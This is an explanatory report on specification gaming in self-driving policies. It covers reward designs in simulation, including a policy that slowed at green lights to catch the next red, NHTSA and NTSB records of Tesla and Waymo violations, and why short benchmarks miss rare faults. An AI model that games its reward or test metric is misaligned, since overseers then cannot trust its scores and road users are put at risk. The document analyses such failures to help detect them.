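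| Pedestrian walks over a crossing | 64 | Stopped before it in 14%, drove behind the pedestrian in 71%, drove in front in 15% |

The policy followed the rule about turning lanes almost perfectly, although no reward term covers it. The reward for staying near the centre of a lane may have helped, since a car that turns from the wrong lane has to cut across other lanes. The timing of its lane changes was still not quite what other road users would expect. Before right turns, the car usually changed lanes almost at once, but before left turns it waited until only one to three seconds were left.

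At crossings, the policy's behaviour is consistent with a reward that penalises collisions and delay but not discourtesy. Driving behind a walking pedestrian avoids a collision and loses little time. Sisask and colleagues count this as yielding, though a pedestrian might not, and including it brings the yielding rate for walking pedestrians to 85%. Pedestrians waiting at the kerb crossed first less than half the time.

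These scenes compare the policy with traffic rules, while the Waymax scenes compare it with human drivers. In the Waymax scenes, the Tartu policy was on average 8.3 metres from where the human driver had been at the same moment, compared with 5.9 metres for Gigaflow. It also covered 20% more distance than the human drivers, compared with 7% more for Gigaflow. This may be partly because the Tartu reward has no penalty for speeding, though the study does not examine this.

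Removing the lane terms from the reward seems to make driving less conventional. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a self-play policy whose reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. On interPlan, a set of unusual hand-built scenes, it scored 61 out of 100 for driving in the correct direction and 11 for comfort. A rule-based planner called PDM scored 100 and 94, but their overall scores were almost the same, at 42.1 and 41.7. A hybrid of the two planners scored 96 for direction and slightly higher overall, so much of the wrong-way driving was probably unnecessary, though some of these scenes may give a car good reason to leave its lane.

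### When a detailed reward made cars stand still

Jaeger and colleagues found that a more detailed reward can fail where a simpler one works. This is evidence against adding terms until the reward fully describes good driving, an approach the Tartu and interPlan results might suggest.

The detailed reward was Roach, the shaped one under which some policies learned to sit through green lights. At every moment, hand-written rules calculate where the car should be, which way it should face and how fast it should go, and the reward rises as the car gets closer to each target. Jaeger and colleagues compared Roach with their own reward, which is based only on route completion, at two mini-batch sizes. The mini-batch size is the number of simulated moments the algorithm averages over before each adjustment to the network. Large mini-batches make it practical to train with many simulators at once.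 The table gives the CARLA driving score out of 100, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the policies trained on Roach settled on not driving on many routes. The terms for position and direction rewarded this, because a car standing in its lane is already in the right place and facing the right way, and falls short only on speed. By the end of training, the policies had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

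A simplified example shows why they got stuck. Suppose a drive lasts a minute, with ten steps a second, and position, direction and speed are each worth up to 1 point per step. A parked car gets 2 points per step for position and direction, or 1,200 in total. A beginner that sets off at the right speed and crashes after five seconds gets 150. A skilled driver gets 1,800, but a policy that improves gradually has to pass through the beginner's stage first, where every attempt to drive scores worse than staying parked.

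Jaeger and colleagues call this a local minimum, meaning a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. It is a failure to learn rather than an exploit, since good driving would have scored higher. Even so, the reward contributed by giving cars points for standing still. The researchers suspect that larger mini-batches make local minima harder to escape because they reduce the random variation that might otherwise move the policy away from them.

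Their own reward for each step is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T,

where RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward during a lesser infraction, such as speeding. T is 1 if the car has just crashed or run a red light, which also ends the drive, and otherwise 0. A parked car earns nothing. On the 1 km routes used in training, every ten metres is worth 1 point, so even a beginner that crashes after 20 metres comes out 1 point ahead of a parked car. The total cannot exceed 100, so a policy cannot collect reward forever by repeating some trick.

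These cars start moving because driving earns more reward than parking, even when a crash halfway along the route is certain. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, and a parked car earns 0. Knox and colleagues count this as a flaw. It helps untrained policies learn in a simulator, where crashes harm nobody, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a car should set off on a real road.

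The comparison shows that simple rewards are not always easier to exploit than detailed ones, but not that they are always better. With the smaller mini-batch, Roach scored 13 points higher. The route-completion reward is simple mainly in that it has a single source of points, and it still needs a list of penalties. On nuPlan, where the simulation continues after the car reaches its goal, the designers had to add a small bonus for every moment of the drive, which a parked car would also collect. A reward can also be too simple. Jaeger and colleagues point to a 2023 system by Lu and colleagues that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. If other traffic reacts, the best policy under that reward is to stay parked. The cars learned to drive only because they were also imitating people and the replayed traffic in their simulator would crash into a parked car.

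The route-completion policy reached a driving score of 64 after training on 300 million samples with a mini-batch of 16,384. Its predecessor with Roach's original settings had scored 22, but the two differ in much more than their rewards. Missing motorway exits remains a common fault. This is another failure to learn, because a car that misses its exit loses the points for the rest of the route.

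Jaeger and colleagues do describe waiting at green lights for the next red as an exploit. Fully trained policies still showed a trace of this behavior. One slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up again after passing it. The researchers presume slowing down improved its chances of catching the next red.

### Driving among copies and among strangers

In self-play, a driving policy trains in traffic made up of copies of itself. To test how much a policy depends on this, Distelzweig and colleagues selected 1,000 difficult scenes from recorded Waymo data, with merges, blocked lanes and dense traffic. Their self-play policy controlled one car, and they varied what controlled the others.

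The policy caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, but about ten times as many among cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule-based model that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. More training did not steadily narrow the gap, even after 100 billion steps. A second policy, whose reward also covered comfort and lane position, had an even larger gap, so the lack of those terms in the first policy's reward does not explain it. Distelzweig and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the policy had adapted too closely to the drivers it trained with, and do not call it reward hacking. Crashing lowers the policy's reward, so the collisions show a failure to learn how to drive among unfamiliar drivers.

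Their overall scores are less clear-cut. Each scene is scored out of 100, and the score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and lane position.

| Planner | Among self-play cars | Among IDM cars | Among recorded human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| PDM (rule-based) | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
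| SMART (imitation) | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |

PDM never trained with the self-play policy, but it also did better among self-play cars than among IDM cars, and by a similar proportion. Self-play cars may be easier to drive among, perhaps because, unlike IDM cars, they can swerve. Recorded traffic is harder because it does not react to the tested car. SMART was the only one of the three whose best score came in recorded traffic. It had learned from human recordings in the same dataset, so it may have behaved more as the recorded drivers would have expected. It may also have stayed closer to the original driver's path, where the replayed cars leave room.

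A group of identical drivers can also settle on conventions that humans do not share. Suppose that two cars approach a crossing, and that going first saves a car one second, worth about 0.05 points under the Tartu reward. A collision costs at least 1 point at the test settings. If the other car gives way with probability q, going first gains 0.05q on average and loses at least 1 − q, so it pays only if

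0.05q > 1 − q,

which requires q to be above about 0.95. Going first is therefore worthwhile only for a driver who can be almost certain that the other will give way.

In self-play, two cars that meet at a junction can be certain which of them will go first, because the same network decides for both. They might settle on the main-road car or the side-road car. Either arrangement avoids collisions, and the reward does not favour the one the law requires. Human drivers use signs and road markings to agree on who goes first, but these cars could even use something unrelated to the road layout, such as which of them is slightly faster. Whichever arrangement emerges early may persist, because a car that departs from it risks a crash.

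The Tartu encounters at yield lines fit this explanation. The lines had almost no effect on how the cars avoided each other, so the cars must have used some other cue, which the study did not identify.

In CARLA, where other software drove the surrounding cars, some of the Tartu policy's failures seem to have happened because those cars did not behave as the cars in its training had. Sometimes it pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching, both cars braked, and neither made room. Two of its 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relies too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. One would expect the same failures from a policy that never learned to give way properly, so these cases do not prove that the Tartu policy had a convention of its own.

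A cleaner test would put two policies, trained separately on the same reward, on the same road. If each drove safely among its own copies but collided with the other, the cause would have to be something each had learned from its own group. Distelzweig and colleagues ran a similar test, placing their policy among cars from a second self-play run. It caused more collisions there than among its own copies, but the second run had used a different reward, which could also explain the increase.

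Gigaflow's developers tried to prevent this dependence by making the copies less alike. Besides randomising the weights, they had up to 5% of cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. In the Waymax scenes, where a version of IDM drove the other cars, Gigaflow collided in 0.43% of scenes and the main Tartu policy in 2.2%. Both had trained with randomised weights, so the weights alone cannot explain the difference.

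## The record of automated cars on public roads

Researchers could explain the Tartu cars' red-light trick because they had the reward, the simulator and the trained policy. For a car on a public road, outsiders usually have a video, a crash report and the company's statements. These records contain many breaches of traffic law, and some look like the exploits found in simulation. The cases below run to November 2026, but none of the recall reports, investigation files or company statements on them attributes a breach to the optimisation of a metric.

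Most of the documents come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A company that recalls its cars has to file a report with NHTSA, even if the remedy is a software update. The company writes the report, so the stated cause is the company's own account.

### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla released software that let some cars roll through stop signs. The cars belonged to early testers of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. The recall report, as The EV Report quotes it, describes a function "designed to allow" a car to pass through an all-way stop without stopping. According to Hill (2022), the car could do this at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), and only if seven conditions were met. These included detecting no relevant moving traffic, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.

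The documents show that Tesla's engineers chose the behaviour and wrote down when it was allowed, so it was not specification gaming. The engineers specified something illegal, whereas in gaming a learner finds a gap in the specification. Someone who saw only the driving might well have called it gaming, and it would count as a loophole under Knox and colleagues' check. Hill notes that the engineers' reason is unknown, and they could have been trying to save time or to make the cars drive more like people.

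According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla met the agency twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the "rolling stop" function. Tesla knew of no related crashes at the time. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla promised in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* to start releasing the update in early February.

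A year later, in February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta. The examples in the recall notice again included incomplete stops, as well as driving straight on from a turn-only lane (Fortune, 2023). This time NHTSA had identified concerns in four kinds of road situation and asked Tesla to file a recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, 2023).

### Red lights and opposing lanes

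NHTSA opened a broader investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas in October 2025. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction against a red light. Other reports describe cars that crossed double yellow lines, turned into oncoming lanes, or went straight on from turn-only lanes, as in the 2023 recall.

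The Tartu policy also ran red lights and used the oncoming lane, but this similarity is weak evidence that the behaviours share a cause. Some drivers complained that the car's display showed the wrong colour for the light, which suggests a perception error. At least some cars stopped fully at the red light and then drove on. A car might do that because it mistook another lane's green light for its own, because it had copied impatient drivers, or because its training rewarded progress too much. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This clustering suggests a local cause, such as a confusing signal or a map error, more than a general tendency to run red lights.

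NHTSA had 62 complaints and 14 company crash reports by December 2025, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what the car detected, whether that conflicted with its map, and what it planned to do. If the timeline showed that the car had detected a red light and planned to cross anyway, it would rule out a misread light. It would not show whether the policy had learned to do this from human recordings or from a reward, because the plan would look the same either way. None of the letter's eleven requests covers training data or rewards.

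Tesla's answers were due in January 2026. In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the violations. NHTSA's published documents on the case do not state a cause.

A parallel investigation shows that NHTSA can identify a cause when the evidence points to perception. The investigation concerns FSD in glare, fog and similar conditions. It began with four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. When NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026, it wrote that Tesla's responses had revealed more crashes, and that in each one FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path" (NHTSA, 2026). According to Electrek, the case covered nine incidents by then.

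Reports of individual crashes are much less informative. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which Tesla's own data confirmed that its driver assistance was on. This doesn't establish whether the car missed the sign, misjudged the other vehicle or did something it had been trained to do. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths and questions how much the public can learn from heavily redacted federal records. In October 2026, NHTSA was still deciding whether to investigate a newer allegation, made in a petition, that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones. The agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes.

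### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo taxi failing to stop for one. The car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

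In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the fault, which is the most detailed public explanation of a traffic violation in any of these cases. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. Software released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

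This happened only because the car wrongly predicted that it was in the way and also ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped for the stop arm. Waymo says the remedy changed that ranking, so that the car no longer "prioritizes" getting out of the way over staying stopped.

This case comes closest to the failures in simulation, because giving one reasonable aim too much priority over another produced dangerous driving. Whether it counts as specification gaming depends on facts the report omits. The priority might have been a hand-written rule, a penalty that the planner weighs while driving, or a preference learned from rewards. If it was learned, and passing the bus scored higher in training, the case would be an example of metric exploitation on a public road. If engineers wrote the rule, it was an ordinary design error.

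The explanation may also be incomplete. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which reached most cars in mid-September, and that the first known event was on 22 September. Education Week (2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of the nine happened before the release, that violation needs another explanation.

Waymo installed the fix gradually from 5 to 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) noted that the Austin school district had reported five more incidents that month. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet.

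One later incident had a cause that no change to the driving policy would have removed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so a policy trained on recordings of local drivers would have had bad examples to copy, but the Waymo car had stopped before any of them went by.

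In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place. The size of that majority is not public, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the filing hides the total. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency is still looking for the causes of the later incidents. The NTSB, which is investigating separately, has not published a probable cause.

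Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations are also a proxy, because they depend on cameras, police and how often the cars meet a school bus, which is seldom during the summer holidays. A better measure would be the share of encounters in which the car stayed stopped. NHTSA had already requested the denominator, the number of times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

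### Cars that obstruct other traffic

Driving that is lawful but ignores what other people on the road expect is harder to investigate. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise, then a large robotaxi company, after reports that its cars braked hard without apparent need or stopped and blocked the road. The agency closed the case in 2024, after Cruise recalled its software. Braking hard and waiting for help can both score well on a metric that counts collisions and ignores the drivers behind. The same behavior would be expected from a car that misjudges other vehicles or follows a rule to stop when in doubt.

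During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and held up traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first, and that the outage caused a surge of these requests. The obstruction therefore came from a precaution that Waymo had designed.

The feature behind the school-bus recall was meant to prevent this kind of obstruction, at least for buses. A rule that makes driving more considerate in most traffic can cause a car to break the law in a situation its designers did not foresee, even if no score is involved.

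### Sorting the cases by cause

The table covers the cases with enough documentation to classify, or at least to say why they can't be classified.

| Case | What the documents report | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops | Engineers set the conditions and the top speed | Written rule |
| Tesla, red lights and opposing lanes | Some wrong signal colours on the display; no cause stated | Unknown |
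| Tesla, crashes in poor visibility | FSD lost or never detected the vehicle ahead | Perception error |
| Waymo, school buses in autumn 2025 | The car put clearing the way above staying stopped | Trade-off between aims, after a prediction error |
| Waymo, school bus on 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gave the wrong answer | Human error |
| Waymo, other school-bus incidents after the fix | NHTSA is looking for the causes | Unknown |
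| Waymo, dark traffic lights | Cars waited for confirmation from staff | Written rule |

The filings for two other Waymo recalls from 2026 reveal little about why the cars behaved as they did. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a car might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. If a car detects possible flooding and continues, its software has presumably weighed the risk badly, but the description doesn't explain how it weighs risks. In the other recall, cars could enter closed motorway construction zones and continue at speed. According to NHTSA's summary, the planned remedy is to make the software detect and avoid such zones, which suggests a detection problem but doesn't prove there was one.

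No case in the table is attributed to behaviour copied from human drivers. This may be due more to the limits of the documents than to the cars, because confirming such a cause would require the recordings that the policy learned from.

### What developers disclose about training

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's training in unusual detail. Waymo builds three systems from the same underlying model: the Simulator, the Driver, which plans the car's path, and the Critic, which evaluates driving. In what Waymo calls the inner loop, the Driver learns by reinforcement learning in simulation, "receiving rewards or penalties based on its actions". In the outer loop, the Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the Critic checks in simulation that the problem is gone.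 A separate onboard system also checks each planned path.

The post therefore confirms that a company with cars on the road trains them on rewards, which is a precondition for the failures seen in simulation. It does not list the reward's terms or their weights. Waymo says that it trains the Driver to be "safe, comfortable, and compliant", but a reader can't tell whether delaying the cars behind affects the reward. The Critic both flags poor driving for correction and checks new versions, so if it failed to recognise some discourtesy as poor driving, it would miss the behaviour at both stages. Waymo's engineers and its final safety review might still catch it.

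Published research adds only a little information. Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a system to imitate human drivers, with penalties only for collisions and leaving the road. There is no public evidence that Waymo's taxis use a similar reward.

Tesla has disclosed less about rewards. It said in 2024 that version 12 of FSD replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a neural network trained on millions of video clips. If such a network learned rolling stops from the drivers in the clips, a regulator would not find the behavior written out as a list of seven conditions.

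### Miles per disengagement

Other metrics reward the company instead of the car. For example, newspapers and investors rank companies by miles per disengagement, which they calculate from reports that California has long required.

Suppose a test car drives 10,000 miles and gets into 50 doubtful situations, five of which would end in a crash if the safety driver did not intervene. A cautious driver takes over in all 50, which gives 200 miles per disengagement. A bolder driver waits to see how each situation develops and takes over only in the five, which gives 2,000. The software is the same in both cases, but the bolder driver runs a greater risk because late interventions sometimes fail.

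The company also has some discretion over the figure. California's definition covers takeovers that safe operation required, so somebody has to decide afterwards which ones qualify. A company can improve the figure by testing on wide, quiet roads. The software can also improve it by driving so timidly that the safety driver rarely feels the need to step in, which delays the cars behind. None of this proves that any particular company has manipulated its numbers, but it makes comparisons between companies nearly worthless.

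In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the annual disengagement report with reports of system failures. It also proposed collecting data on hard braking and immobilised vehicles. Counting immobilised vehicles would capture obstruction of other road users that disengagement counts miss. Counting hard braking could discourage some necessary braking, as with the training rewards that penalised hard braking.

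Tesla's safety statistics have drawn similar complaints. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind Tesla's claims for FSD weak and misleading. The office also blamed gaps in the data NHTSA collects.

### What it would take to trace a breach to a metric

An investigator would first need the reward or score, including its weights, that the company used for the car's software version. The investigator could then use the car's log of the incident to reconstruct the scene in a simulator and run Knox and colleagues' check. At a stopped school bus, for instance, the car in the corrected drive would wait until the stop arm folds away.

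A higher score for the breach would show an incentive, but the car might have learned the behaviour another way, such as by copying human drivers. An investigator could test this by running versions of the policy from before and after reinforcement learning through the same scenes. If the imitation version waited for the bus and the optimised version drove on, copying would be an unlikely explanation. Retraining the policy with the suspected reward term changed would give stronger evidence. Outsiders cannot run either test on commercial cars.

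NHTSA could probably ask for much of this. Its letters to both companies rely on a law that lets it conduct any investigation needed to enforce vehicle-safety rules. It asked Waymo for the planned paths, the predicted movements of other road users, an explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation, and the metrics Waymo uses to assess safety. It did not ask which metrics Waymo uses for training. Companies can also request confidential treatment for their answers, so the public might never learn of a cause that NHTSA found.

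Even without access to the reward, a regulator could get some evidence from staged tests by putting successive software releases through the same encounter with a stopped school bus and recording when the behaviour changed. Waymo instead found its problem through road data. According to its recall report to NHTSA, engineers identified the behaviour in October 2025 while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses.

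## Why these failures are hard to predict and detect in cars that drive well

Whatever tests Waymo ran before its August 2025 release did not keep the school-bus fault off the road. Other developers will probably have the same problem, because a car that drives well makes few mistakes for a test to catch, and some of those mistakes don't look like mistakes. The difficulty of catching rare mistakes follows from simple arithmetic. Failures would also be hard to predict if driving can change abruptly as policies improve, but the evidence for this is weaker and comes mostly from small simulations.

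### Rare breaches and short tests

Suppose that a car breaks a traffic rule once per 10,000 km on average, at random moments. The chance that it drives d km without a breach is

e^(−d/10,000).

The formula gives a 10,000 km test a 37% chance of missing the breach. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once has to drive about 30,000 km.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event never happens in n trials, we can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 3/n. Drug researchers apply the rule to side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that a drug may still have a side effect nobody has seen. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000.

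Driving benchmarks are much shorter than 30,000 km. NAVSIM's main test set has 12,146 scenes of four seconds each, or at most about 13.5 hours of driving. At an average of 30 km/h, that is roughly 400 km, which gives a 4% chance of including a breach that happens once per 10,000 km. Even if the breach occurred, it would affect one scene and lower the average score by less than 0.0001.

This comparison is a little unfair to NAVSIM, whose developers chose difficult moments instead of ordinary driving. By the rule of three, a planner with no failures in the whole set probably fails in fewer than one in 4,000 scenes of the same kind. The equivalent distance in kilometres depends on how often a car meets such scenes.

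In the best-known study of this sort, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

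| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| No events, so the rate is probably no higher than the human one | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| That a car 20% better than humans really is better | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

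The distance needed to show that cars drive better than humans grows as the difference between them shrinks. Showing that cars are 5% better would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also note that safer cars are harder to assess because they produce fewer events to count.

Breaches of traffic law or convention happen far more often than fatal crashes, so they are easier to find than RAND's figures for deaths suggest. Fleets have also grown since 2016. Three thousand cars, about as many as Waymo recalled in December 2025, would cover 275 million miles in five months if each drove as much as RAND assumed. But a company usually drives that far only after it has started carrying the public, and some of the evidence no longer applies whenever a software update changes how the cars drive.

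Testers can stage the situations they worry about. If a car meets a stopped school bus once per 5,000 km and wrongly passes one bus in 50, it commits one breach per 250,000 km on average. Testers would need about 750,000 km of ordinary driving to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach. On a test track, they would need about 150 encounters with a bus.

A staged test can reveal a fault only if the scene includes whatever triggers it. Waymo's cars passed school buses after wrongly predicting that they themselves were in the way, and a test in which the car stopped well back from the bus might not have produced that prediction.

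A car can also have many rare faults. If it has a hundred independent ones, each occurring once per 10,000 km, a 30,000 km test will miss about five of them on average.

### What testing leaves behind

Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error removes the obvious loopholes in a reward. To calculate what would then happen to the rest, we can imagine a car that starts with four faults, whose engineers drive it for 10,000 km and fix every fault they see.

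| One breach per | Chance that the test misses it | Breaches per million km before | Average after fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 0.005% | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 km | 37% | 100 | 37 |
| 100,000 km | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 km | 99% | 1 | 1 |

The testing was well worth doing, because the engineers have removed about 96% of the breaches. But testing the repaired car on the same recorded scenes may mislead them. It will pass every scene, because they fixed all the faults those scenes could reveal, but it will still commit about 47 breaches per million km on new roads. The rule of three holds only for driving that the engineers have not already used to find faults.

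Benchmark designers also select which scenes to include. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that most recorded driving is too easy to be useful. A car that kept a constant speed and heading scored 79 out of 100 on the unfiltered recordings, where the human drivers scored 91. The developers therefore dropped every scene in which the constant-speed car scored above 80. They also dropped scenes in which the human scored below 80, mainly to remove errors in the labels. On the remaining scenes, the constant-speed car scored 22 and the humans 95.

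The filter mostly removed scenes in which the car stood still or drove fast in a straight line. It may well have removed scenes of a car waiting in the exit queue, because staying put scores well when even the reference planner can hardly move forward. If so, the benchmark seldom tests whether a planner would pull out of a queue. The rule about human scores can also remove informative scenes. For example, a driver who mounts the pavement to let an ambulance through leaves the drivable area and scores zero, so the rule would remove that scene.

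Both rules make sense for ranking planners. Without them, a planner that did not use its cameras would get a respectable score, and some scenes would have no acceptable solution. But a score of 95 on the filtered scenes does not estimate how often a car would drive well on an ordinary trip.

Some harder test sets, such as the World Engine scenes that Zhu and colleagues used, consist of scenes where an earlier planner failed. These sets can make a newer planner look better than it is. Suppose an old planner and a new one each fail in 300 of 10,000 scenes, and 60 of those scenes are the same. On a test set made from the old planner's failures, the old planner fails every scene and the new one fails 20%. The new planner looks five times better, although it fails just as often overall, because the test leaves out the other 240 scenes where the new planner fails.

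Real planners probably share more failures than that, because a dark, crowded junction is hard for all of them. The bias also matters less when researchers compare two planners that were not used to build the set, as Zhu and colleagues did.

One alternative is to choose test situations without reference to any planner. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) rendered new camera images from positions around the place the human driver had reached after four seconds. The positions were half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on each side, and five metres apart along the road. A planner then had to continue driving from these positions. The researchers report that this exposed previously unknown failures in popular driving algorithms.

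Even this method leaves out some situations, because Cao and colleagues discarded positions in which the car would already be colliding, off the road, driving against traffic or running a red light. That was reasonable, since a planner should not lose points for a breach it did not commit, but it means the test contains few cases in which a planner has strayed into the oncoming lane and has to get out again.

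### Training and testing on the same score

Longer tests and better scenes do not help if the score does not measure the behaviour. Researchers trained ReCogDrive with PDMS as its reward and then reported its PDMS as the result, so any change in driving that did not affect the reward does not affect the test score either.

Machine-learning researchers normally test a planner on scenes kept out of training to check whether it has memorised its training scenes. This can't reveal a gap in the scoring formula, because they use the same formula for both sets. The wrong-way probes suggest that a planner could use the wrong side of an empty road in all 12,146 test scenes without losing points.

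Scoring the same plans with a different formula reveals more. Zhu and colleagues did this with EPDMS, the extended score, which adds terms for driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and further aspects of comfort.

| Planner | Gain in PDMS | Gain in EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.042 | +0.019 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.026 | +0.019 |
| DiffusionDrive | +0.029 | +0.003 |
| TOAD | +0.001 | −0.003 |
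| NoRD | +0.108 | +0.097 |

NoRD kept most of its gain, while DiffusionDrive's became too small to distinguish from zero. The two formulas weight their terms differently, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure exactly how much of each gain was real. But it does show that anyone who looked only at PDMS would have overrated some of these improvements.

Benchmark developers check their scores against longer simulations, and the results are encouraging. Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners both on short plans and in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83 when each planner made a single plan and 0.89 with the added starting positions.

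However, the scores in that comparison are closely related. *NAVSIM* describes PDMS as an efficient reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score. For the correlation study, Cao and colleagues also had to remove traffic lights, lane keeping and one comfort term from their own score because nuPlan could not evaluate them in closed loop. If neither score measures a fault, the two can agree perfectly about a planner that has it. The correlations are good evidence that scores on short plans predict scores on longer drives, but they provide little evidence about whether the scores cover everything that matters.

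PDM, the rule-based planner that PDMS is named after, uses the same formula to choose its own path. NAVSIM uses PDM to estimate how much progress was possible, and it used PDMS to decide which scenes to keep. A gap in the formula can therefore affect both the choice of scenes and the scores given in them.

It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial cars. Companies have road data, safety drivers and their own reviewers, and Waymo has described several layers of checking. Even NAVSIM calculates whether a planner keeps to the correct side of the road, and researchers can look at the result although the main score leaves it out. The argument applies to a company only if its checks miss the same failures as its reward, and outsiders cannot find out whether they do.

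### Breaches that resemble good driving

A reviewer may watch a car breach a driving convention and not recognise it, because the manoeuvre can look like skilled driving. When a car jumps the queue for an exit by merging into a small gap without making anyone brake hard, a ten-second clip of the exit would show it signal, match the speed of the queue and move in smoothly. To recognise the queue-jumping, the reviewer would need to see the minute before and know why the other cars were waiting. An automatic search for collisions and harsh braking would probably miss the clip.

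Human drivers jump queues too, which makes the statistics harder. If no human ever did it and a policy did it at 3% of busy exits, testers would have a 95% chance of seeing it within about 100 exits. Now suppose that humans do it at 2% of exits. Seeing the car do it once no longer proves anything, and testers have to show that it does so more often than people. With the method that Kalra and Paddock used for crashes, a test with 95% confidence and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) would need

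n = 0.03 × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (0.03 − 0.02))²,

or about 1,900 exits. That assumes that somebody already knows the human rate exactly. Kalra and Paddock point out that even the human crash rate is uncertain, because people leave many crashes unreported. Nobody keeps comparable records of queue-jumping.

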